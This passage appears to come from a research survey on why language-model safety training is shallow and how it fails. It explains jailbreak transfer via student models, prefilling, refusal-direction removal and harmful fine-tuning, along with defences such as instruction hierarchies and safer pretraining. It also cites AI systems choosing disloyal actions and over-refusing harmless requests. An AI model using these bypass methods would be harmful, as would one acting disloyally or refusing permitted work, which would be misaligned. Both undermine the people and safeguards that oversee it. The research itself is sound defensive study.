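The theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists, but not that an attacker can find it. Its method draws the prompt from the model's bad component. Nobody can extract that component from a real model, although the fine-tuned copy was a good enough substitute in the experiment. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, and a useful harmful answer may need many correct sentences. However, the prompt length it gives is an upper bound, so a shorter prompt may work. The theorem also doesn't account for filters outside the model. Experiments are therefore needed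 to measure how much time and skill an attack takes.

### Why attacks transfer between models

Attackers can often develop a jailbreak on a model they have downloaded and then use it on a commercial one. Guo, Xie and colleagues described such transfer between models fine-tuned from the same base in their 2022 survey, but it also happens between models from different developers.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 attack techniques to 313 harmful requests and took ten answers from each model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. They measured how similarly two models represent text by comparing which harmless prompts had nearby activations in each model. An attack's strength on one model was always a good guide to its success on the other for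 the most similar pairs, but only sometimes for less similar pairs.

The researchers then deliberately made models more similar. They trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and none of its answers to harmful ones. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong on the student became more successful on the teacher. An attacker could therefore train a student of a commercial model and practise attacks on it, without sending the commercial model a single suspicious request.

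This is better evidence than a correlation, but training on a teacher's answers may copy behaviors that the similarity score does not capture. Similarity stopped rising early in training while transfer kept improving, which suggests that the measured similarity between representations does not fully explain the transfer.

Shared training data could explain why representations are similar. Angell and colleagues note that models in one family often share data or descend from the same larger model. They found that training one model further on another's answers barely changed the models' similarity, but they did not vary the pre-training data separately, so its contribution remains unknown. The 2026 results on role confusion suggest a different common cause. In models from several developers, a text's style outweighed its role tags, so an attack could transfer by exploiting a weakness in how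 models handle roles, even if their representations differ in other ways.

Attacks also don't always transfer from one model to another. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3, whose developer had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play. Other attacks still worked on Claude, so this training blocked one technique without removing the underlying weakness.

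### The instruction hierarchy

Developers try to teach models which instructions take priority. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy. The company's current version ranks system messages first, then messages from the application developer, then messages from the user, then the output of tools. A model should obey a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with every higher-ranked one. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model should refuse to give it to a user but still help with the rest of the user's request.

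In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking. Each task had a simple rule, such as keeping a password secret, and a short program that checked whether the answer followed it. An attacker model tried different messages against the current version of GPT-5-Mini and submitted its best one. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model could not score well by refusing everything.

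Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, offered bonuses for successful attacks, and let them revise their attempts as many times as they wanted.

| Model | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Average attempts per task | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
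| After training, with a second check on answers | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

The improvement extended to tasks unlike those in training. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, so safety training can generalise further than the mismatch explanation might suggest. But the model got no better at handling conflicts between system and developer messages, and users' preference for its answers dropped slightly. When Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

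Other models follow the hierarchy less reliably. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a test in which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. It also cites evidence that a false claim of expertise can override the hierarchy.

Kariyappa and Suh examined the written reasoning of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find out where models go wrong. A model can overlook an instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or reach the right decision and then fail to follow it in the answer. Adding up to eight harmless exchanges between two conflicting instructions generally caused more failures. In the tests of simple rules, a growing share of Gemma's and Qwen's failures came from overlooking the earlier instruction. On safety tasks, Claude mostly failed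 by reaching the right decision and then not following it. In one example, a model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code, but then included the code in its answer when describing its instructions. This diagnosis is partly uncertain because written reasoning may not reflect everything a model computes.

In a separate test, the system message told Gemma to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. Gemma followed the system message in 61.7% of cases when one exchange came between the two instructions, and in none when eight did. Yet when Kariyappa and Suh asked it only whether the instructions conflicted, it detected the conflict almost perfectly. A model that can apply the hierarchy may therefore still fail to do so during another task.

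### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Another approach changes the model so that it receives each token's role directly. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) adds a learned list of numbers to each token's embedding according to the token's role. ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues, instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The token keeps the same information, but the model can tell it apart from an instruction. An attacker cannot avoid the rotation by writing in a different style, because the application uses it on everything from an outside source.

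Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six pre-trained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. Their main test placed an unrelated instruction in either part of the input, and a model scored well if it obeyed that instruction only when it appeared in the instruction part. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over standard models that marked the two parts with special tokens. ISE brought no consistent gain. The table shows the average share of test cases in which an indirect injection worked.

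| Test | Standard model | ASIDE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar kinds of input | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar kinds of input | 45% | 36% |

ASIDE's effect varied widely around these averages. On the third test, it cut the attack success rate from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. Against direct attacks by users, it helped on two tests, made little difference on one and made no difference on another. The rotation itself appears to cause the benefit, because models obeyed injected text almost twice as often when the researchers gave that text the embeddings of instructions.

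These tests used single exchanges and fixed sets of attacks, so they do not show how well ASIDE would work in a long conversation or against an attacker who adapts to it. ASIDE also requires the application to know in advance which text is data. That is easy for a program that only summarises emails, but harder for an agent that must act on reasonable requests in them. Even an agent that never follows instructions in data still has to use the data, so a false price or wrong bank account number on a web page can mislead it.

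## Why does safety training leave pre-trained behaviour in place?

Safety training can make a model refuse nearly every harmful request without removing the knowledge it would need to answer. Like planted backdoors, harmful knowledge can survive later training that has little to do with it. For instance, a training example in which the model declines to explain a poison does little to change what it has learned about chemistry.

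Researchers have proposed four explanations for why refusals are easy to undo. Safety training may mainly change the first few words of an answer. Refusal may depend largely on one pattern in the model's activations. The safety data may be too small to outweigh the pre-training data. Finally, later fine-tuning may inadvertently change the weights that safety relies on. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same model.

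### Stored or relearned?

A safety-trained model may start giving harmful answers again because training taught it to refuse but left the old behaviour intact in its weights. Alternatively, training may have partly erased the behaviour, and the model may have relearned it from a few examples. Restricting who can fine-tune a model gives a company some protection against relearning, but none against prompts that bypass the refusals and elicit behaviour the model has retained.

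Two experiments can distinguish these cases. In a no-training test, researchers try to bring the behaviour back without updating the weights or giving the model the content of the answer. If they succeed, the weights already held that content.

A withheld-answers test uses fine-tuning to check whether a safety-trained model still stores answers it no longer gives. Researchers take a model that no longer answers 200 unrelated questions about a dangerous subject, fine-tune it on the answers to 100 of them, and test it on the other 100. They repeat this with a control model whose pre-training data left the subject out. If only the safety-trained model recovers the untaught answers, it had stored them. If neither model recovers them, but the safety-trained one learns the taught answers faster, its earlier training only made the subject easier to relearn.

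### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B the same harmful answers, token by token. At each position they measured the KL divergence, which shows how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL = Σ p_safe × ln(p_safe / p_base)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose there are only two possible openings, and the safety-trained model starts with a refusal 95% of the time and the base model 5% of the time. The divergence is then 2.65, and it would be 0 if both models had the same probabilities. In the experiment, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

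The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If safety training makes the first token of a harmful answer 1,000 times less likely and changes nothing else, the whole answer becomes 1,000 times less likely. But once someone supplies that first token, the rest is as likely as it was in the base model.

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can write the start of its answer, which is called prefilling, and some commercial services have allowed it too. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model gave harmful answers to 42.1% of 330 requests. With 40 tokens, the figure was 57.0%. Five tokens contain very little of a detailed answer, and the model was not trained any further for the test, so its weights still held much of the harmful content.

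Conversely, supplying the opening of a refusal made models without safety training much less likely to give harmful answers. The rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model. Base models have learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing rarely go on to help, so safety training can succeed on standard tests just by making such openings likely. The safety-trained Llama model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

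Common training methods do little to change a model's behaviour beyond the start of a response. People who write example answers don't normally start a harmful one and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so the training rarely penalises that part.

Qi and colleagues therefore trained the Llama model on 256 examples of refusing harmful requests. The refusal came at the start in about half the examples, and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer in the rest. They mixed in harmless instructions to keep the model useful. The table shows the share of the 330 requests on which each attack worked.

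| Attack | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. It remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

Other training methods also affect later parts of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, at tokens 20 to 100, training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference optimisation did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to assess a request before replying, and these models differ from their base model throughout the response.

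Llama 2 and Gemma 7B are old models, and newer ones seem harder to draw into harmful behaviour. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would continue a misaligned course of action that had already begun. GPT-5.2 avoided doing so in about 94% of cases and Claude 4.5 Haiku in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. A model's release date predicted its score better than its size did. This test used misaligned actions instead of harmful questions, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for Llama 2.

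Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a compliant opening usually reduces the safety of this reasoning more than that of the final answer. A test of final answers alone can therefore miss part of the effect.

Researchers disagree about whether a model still recognises a request as harmful once it has begun to comply. In *From Shallow to Deep* (2026), a probe trained to detect harmful requests before the answer began did little better than chance after a compliant opening. But *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal of harmfulness grew clearer as a harmful answer went on, when researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and read the activations at those tokens. The information may still be in the model in a form the first probe could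 not read.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the cause of refusal in a model's activations. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

refusal direction = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless ones

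The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers then removed each activation's component along that direction and left the rest unchanged. For example, if an activation is (3, 4) and the refusal direction lies along the first axis, removal leaves (0, 4).

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model, it identified a direction in the internal activations that controls refusal. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests that they had previously refused, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, would not list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

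The effect of removal depended partly on the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The table shows the share of 159 harmful requests that the altered models answered, based on one response per request.

| Model | With its default system message | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |

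Llama 2's default message contains explicit safety rules, but further tests suggested that its wording alone did not explain the difference. The Llama models can apparently refuse with less reliance on this direction when they have such a message. This gives a downloaded model little protection, because whoever runs it can leave the message out.

Removing the direction requires no training and no examples of harmful answers, which shows that the weights already held the harmful knowledge. The old behaviour does not return unchanged, because the altered models still answer requests as an assistant would, which they learned in post-training. Removing the direction lets them apply this helpfulness to harmful knowledge from pre-training.

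Later work has shown that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although strengthening any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) describes research that found families of directions able to control refusal, and separate signals for recognising harm and for refusing. If these signals are separate, a jailbroken model may detect that a request is harmful and still comply.

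The basic result also holds in newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted working refusal directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) report that removing the direction from GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model, cut refusals by 41–89 percentage points across seven benchmarks. They also report that some refusals of violent, sexual and hateful content survived every version they tried.

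Such results show that some refusals depend on a small part of a model's computation, but post-training may also change how a model reasons. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against concluding from these results that safety as a whole is a filter added to an otherwise unchanged model.

### The size of the pre-training data

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models tend to return to their pre-trained behaviour because they have seen far more pre-training data than safety data. The paper calls this tendency elasticity.

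The argument treats a model as a compressor and its loss as the length of the compressed text. Suppose a model has learned from 10 trillion tokens of pre-training text and 10 million tokens of safety data, and must now make room for something new. Using one more bit per token to encode the pre-training text would add 10 trillion bits to the compressed length. Doing the same for the safety data would add only 10 million bits, so sacrificing the safety data increases the loss far less.

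Ji and colleagues derive a rule for how much a small amount of new data changes the model's fit to each of the older datasets:

change on safety data / change on pre-training data ≈ size of pre-training data / size of safety data

The rule leaves out a constant factor. In this example the ratio is one million, so the fit to the safety data would worsen about a million times as much. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring much further.

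The theorem describes a model that compresses all its data together. Actual fine-tuning computes the loss only on the new data, so no term in it penalises a worse fit to the pre-training text. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. The theorem gives a reason to expect reversion, but only experiments can show whether it happens.

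In one experiment, researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three Llama models. For safety data the gap was often small, such as 0.2845 against 0.2883 for Llama 2 7B. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower loss does not prove that a model resists learning the later behaviour.

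In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but during the unsafe training their safety fell faster and ended lower. The decline then slowed. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models had nearly returned to their pre-trained behaviour, but it could also mean that the models had learned most of what they could from the unsafe examples.

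The most direct evidence on dataset size comes from versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. Safety fell faster in the versions with more pre-training, as the theory predicts. But the range is narrow, and a model with more pre-training may also learn faster from any new data. Larger Qwen models also lost safety faster than smaller ones, but the largest had only 7 billion parameters.

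These results don't show whether the models kept the unsafe behaviour from pre-training or learned it again, because the unsafe examples themselves taught the models to behave unsafely. Ji and colleagues' models are also small and old, and researchers who built alignment material into pre-training did not find the reversion that elasticity predicts. Others have used the theory to design defences. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes most of the reversion to training examples that differ strongly from the safety-trained model's own predictions.

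*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers an explanation for the rapid loss of safety that does not depend on the amount of pre-training data. In its theory, a behaviour is easier to reverse when the model already strongly favours it and expresses it in only a few ways. In the simplest case, the paper measures this narrowness by summing the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. If a model opens its refusals with one word 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the sum is 0.82. If it chooses evenly among ten words, the sum is only 0.10. The theory therefore predicts that a model that begins almost every refusal with the same phrase will lose its safety quickly, and the paper's experiments with more and less varied safety data agreed.

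The theory applies in both directions, so strongly misaligned models should also be easy to change. Huang and colleagues found that models that had lost their safety training regained it faster than they had first learned it. Some trace of it must have remained, even though the models no longer behaved safely. Fast relearning is therefore not unique to pre-trained behaviour, which weakens the case that it results from the size of the pre-training data.

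### Loss of safety under ordinary fine-tuning

Models can lose their refusals when developers fine-tune them on harmless material such as maths problems. A model has billions of weights, so one might expect an unrelated task to miss the few that matter for safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give three conditions under which it will not:

1. Safety depends on a small number of directions in the space of possible weights, and small movements along them do a lot of damage.
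2. Fine-tuning at first moves the weights almost entirely in other directions, so it looks harmless.
3. As the weights change, the direction that best reduces the fine-tuning loss changes too, and this bends the path towards the directions that matter for safety.

When all three hold, movement along the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, t². The damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. At these rates, doubling the training time would make the movement four times as large and the damage 16 times as large, so a model could seem stable and then suddenly lose its safety. The result covers only early fine-tuning, and the main proof assumes that the model starts out perfectly trained for safety.

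Springer and colleagues tested models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters and confirmed that safety was concentrated in a few directions. Checking the third condition would have taken too much computation, so their claim that the loss of safety is inevitable depends on a condition they have not measured. They also scored how far each fine-tuning run had moved the weights along the sensitive directions. When they updated all the weights, the score mostly separated harmless datasets from damaging ones, such as bad medical advice. It did not clearly separate them when they used LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights.

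In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how little harmless data it takes to weaken safety training. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 ordinary instructions. Some versions had first received extra safety training. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that produced unsafe answers.

| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | After 100 harmless examples |
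| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% |

More safety training of the same kind gave little protection. Choosing the harmless examples that one ranking method rated as conflicting least with safety reduced the damage to Llama, but the model still answered more than half of the requests unsafely. This fits Springer and colleagues' view that avoiding conflict at the start is not enough.

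The fine-tuning was fairly harsh, however, and damaged more than safety. The standard Llama model's score on a broad knowledge test also fell, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, its rate of unsafe answers was only 2.4% after 100 examples, but 44.8% after 5,000. The corresponding rates for the standard Qwen model were 4.5% and 9.1%. The loss of safety therefore depends heavily on the model and the training method.

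Guo and colleagues argue that the models still detect harmful requests, but that this no longer leads them to refuse. In a layer-by-layer analysis of the activations, the signal for refusing still rose, but the signal for complying rose further. Ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0%. Supplying the start of a refusal also cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model that had received 256 safety examples.

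Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Supplying the start of a refusal also made Qi and colleagues' base models look safe, even though they had never had safety training. Guo and colleagues restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal by copying activations from the intact model's final layer, but very little computation follows that layer, so this would transfer almost any difference between two models. The recovery from ten examples is more informative, and a comparison with a model that had never learned to refuse would make it stronger. If that model needed many more examples, some of the original safety training must have survived.

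Shallow safety also helps explain why fine-tuning can undo safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples. Within six training steps, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed most. The safety of these early tokens was evidently easy to overwrite. When the researchers used a training method that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens from changing much, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

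### Can aligned models return to base-model behaviour?

In November 2026, Sharma and Trivedi reported in *Representational Inertia* that aligned models often behave like their base models again when they work from the base model's activations. Refusals of harmful requests fell almost to zero in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and by about half in OLMo 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Tülu 3 8B. Qwen2.5 14B changed least, mainly because its base model already refused many of the requests. Most answers remained fluent, although about half of Llama 2's were unusable. Random changes of the same size left refusals intact, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

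The activations come from another model and may carry the harmful content with them, so this is not quite a no-training test. The result shows that the aligned model can still process its base model's activations, not that the aligned model's own weights retained everything the base model knew. Sharma and Trivedi address this problem in models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous biology. Using base-model activations brought back much of the lost knowledge. Another test used only the model trained to forget and recovered part of the knowledge, so at least that part was still stored in the model.

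The finding is of limited use to attackers, since anyone with access to the base model could often use that instead. It is mainly useful for testing how much training has changed a model. Sharma and Trivedi also used it to make Llama 3.1 8B more robust by training the model to refuse even when it works from base-model activations, and compared this with other kinds of training.

| Added training | Refusals with base-model activations | Refusals of 26 kinds of jailbreak | Harmless questions answered |
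| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.8% | 51.0% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary refusals | 60.6% | 68.5% | 85.6% |
| Qi and colleagues' recovery examples | 96.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% |
| Refusals from base-model activations | 95.4% | 74.6% | 77.1% |

The harmless questions in the last column come from a test for needless refusals. The two deeper methods did much better than ordinary refusal training when the model worked from base-model activations, but they also made the model refuse more of the harmless questions. Their advantage against jailbreaks was modest, and results for some methods varied by 7 points or more between training runs.

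### Models that resist

Some models keep their safety training much better than others. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on harmful answers using six methods. Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4 9B and Mistral 7B became much less safe after only 13 examples with the most efficient method. Gemma 2 9B withstood five of the six methods, even with 390 examples, and lost its safety only under one form of preference training. It was trained in the same general way as the others, with large-scale pre-training followed by much less post-training, so the imbalance in data alone cannot determine how easily a model loses its safety. Zhang and colleagues did not establish what made Gemma 2 different.

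Zhang and colleagues also found that restoring safety was harder than Guo and colleagues' ten examples suggest. Further safety training only partly repaired the models, and the most effective method reduced Llama's general ability. When harmful fine-tuning had failed to change Gemma 2, some safety training made it less safe. Guo and colleagues had caused the damage with harmless instructions, whereas Zhang and colleagues taught the models harmful answers directly.

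When Zhang and colleagues alternated harmful and safety fine-tuning over several rounds, both became less effective and the models' general ability declined. Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that a model will relearn safety faster each time. Accumulated damage from repeated fine-tuning may have outweighed that advantage.

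## Can pre-training itself be made safer?

Developers can make some weaknesses less likely by changing the text used in pre-training. They can remove harmful text, rewrite or label it, or add text that shows the behaviour they want. Removal works well against specialised knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious, and it withstands far more fine-tuning than earlier safeguards. It works less well against general tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests, and it gives limited protection against someone who plants text in the training data.

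### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pre-trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on subjects related to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for technical terms that Llama 3.3 70B had picked out of 24,453 documents on the subject. It let through any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the main corpus.
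2. A small classifier, which had learned partly from examples labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training, and it kept a lot of harmless biology in the training data. In the last 50 billion tokens of training, the keyword search alone would have removed 9.36% of documents, and the classifier cut this to 4.96%. For the first 500 billion tokens, the researchers chose to be stricter and removed everything the keyword search had flagged.

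The usual test of this knowledge is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, and a model can get 46% of them right by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them. On that version the filtered models did about as well as chance, and their scores on subjects other than biology did not noticeably fall.

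The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the missing material over 10,000 steps. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training better than models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes text on a chosen subject.

They also fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their knowledge of dangerous biology, while the filtered models did not improve. The articles are unlikely to have taught the subject to only one kind of model, so the models with circuit breaking must have kept the knowledge in their weights.

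Ten thousand steps is still not much protection in absolute terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main difficulty would be collecting good training text, and note that the datasets and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make. This argument is less reassuring for a subject with a large open literature, where text would be easier to collect.

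Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, so an agent that can search the web could look up what it never learned. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied abstract. However, a person who can find the right passage may not need a model to read it.

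### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

A model can write an insult or agree to a harmful request without knowing rare facts, so removing examples of such behaviour may not prevent it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept much of the harmful text but changed its form. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite those scoring 1 to 3 as educational text. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into articles explaining why such requests are wrong.

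The researchers also inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe passages. When the finished model writes an answer, the software compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

Maini and colleagues pre-trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data and gave them all ordinary safety training. Every model then refused nearly all harmful requests, but differences appeared after the models were fine-tuned on maths problems.

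| Pre-training data | Harmful requests answered after maths training |
| --- | --- |
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral explanations as well | 20.0% |
| With markers and the special search as well | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest pages gave a worse result than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think that a model that never sees unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The markers had to be in the pre-training data, because adding them only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%. The result in the last row of the table depends partly on the search procedure, which anyone running a downloaded model can switch off.

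Later tests of these models were less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the finished model on harmful examples. It then complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, or more than 60% with the special search switched on.

The timing of such measures matters too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) kept the data sources fixed and changed only when the interventions began. Starting after 20–60% of the training tokens often gave the most robust model under ordinary sampling, but starting at the beginning worked better with methods that steer the output towards safe text.

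Li, Tang and colleagues argue that even perfectly safe training data would not be enough to make a model safe, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. They showed this in an invented medical world where they controlled every fact. The training text stated which drugs led to which outcomes, some of them dangerous. A statement that a drug causes heart failure counted as safe, since patients need to know about side effects. Naming a drug for someone who wants to cause heart failure counted as harmful. A model could learn to work backwards to a drug from harmless outcomes, such as lower blood pressure, and then do the same with dangerous ones.

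Safety Reflection Pretraining uses a small classifier to label training text as safe or unsafe, and inserts the label after about every 100 words. An unsafe label includes the type of harm and the token that ends a text, so the model learns to stop after writing something unsafe. The table shows how often small models gave harmful answers in the invented world, after an attacker supplied the first word or tag of the answer and after harmless fine-tuning.

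| Pre-training data | Start of answer supplied | Harmless fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mentions of dangerous outcomes removed | near 0% | near 0% |
| Harmful statements removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The strictest filter was the safest, but it cut accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. With verdicts, accuracy was 75.0%. Part of the strict filter's loss was inevitable, because it had removed the answers to permitted questions about dangerous side effects.

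Tests on real text suggest that much of the benefit comes from post-training. Li, Tang and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then gave them 330 requests, each followed by the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. A model trained without verdicts complied with 64.2% of the requests. Adding verdicts only to the post-training data cut this to 17.7%, and adding them to both stages cut it to 7.5%. Adding them only to the pre-training data did not reduce compliance (65.5%).

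The method also depends on the provider keeping control of the model. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model complied with 79.5% of harmful requests. It complied with only 7.0% when the provider had mixed about 30 of its own training examples into the fine-tuning data and prompted for a verdict at the start of each answer. A company can enforce both precautions in its own service, but not once people have downloaded the weights.

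### Adding text about AI systems

A base model asked to continue a text as an AI assistant draws on what its corpus contains about AI systems, including many stories and articles about machines that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this material affects behaviour. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on roughly 550 billion tokens:

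- an ordinary model, trained on unfiltered text
- a filtered model, for which they removed documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the corpus
- a model with about 1% of extra text in which AI systems misbehave
- a model with about 1% of extra text in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well

Other language models wrote the extra text, which included news articles, research papers and stories. The test consisted of 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action in the 2,671 situations that the extra text covered. The post-trained models received an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

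| Pre-training data | Base model | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing the existing discussion, and it is also easier. The base model's rate also fell from 40% to 6% in the 1,503 situations that the added text did not cover. Those situations came from textbooks on the same risks and used the same format, so they were fairly similar to the ones it did cover.

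The model trained on bad examples did better than the ordinary one after post-training, which is hard to explain. When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of pre-training, the rate after post-training was 42–43%, well above the ordinary model's. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

Good examples can be added in a short final stage rather than from the start. Adding 500 million tokens of them this way, about a tenth of the full amount, also gave a rate of 9% after post-training. A developer could therefore apply the method to a base model it already has.

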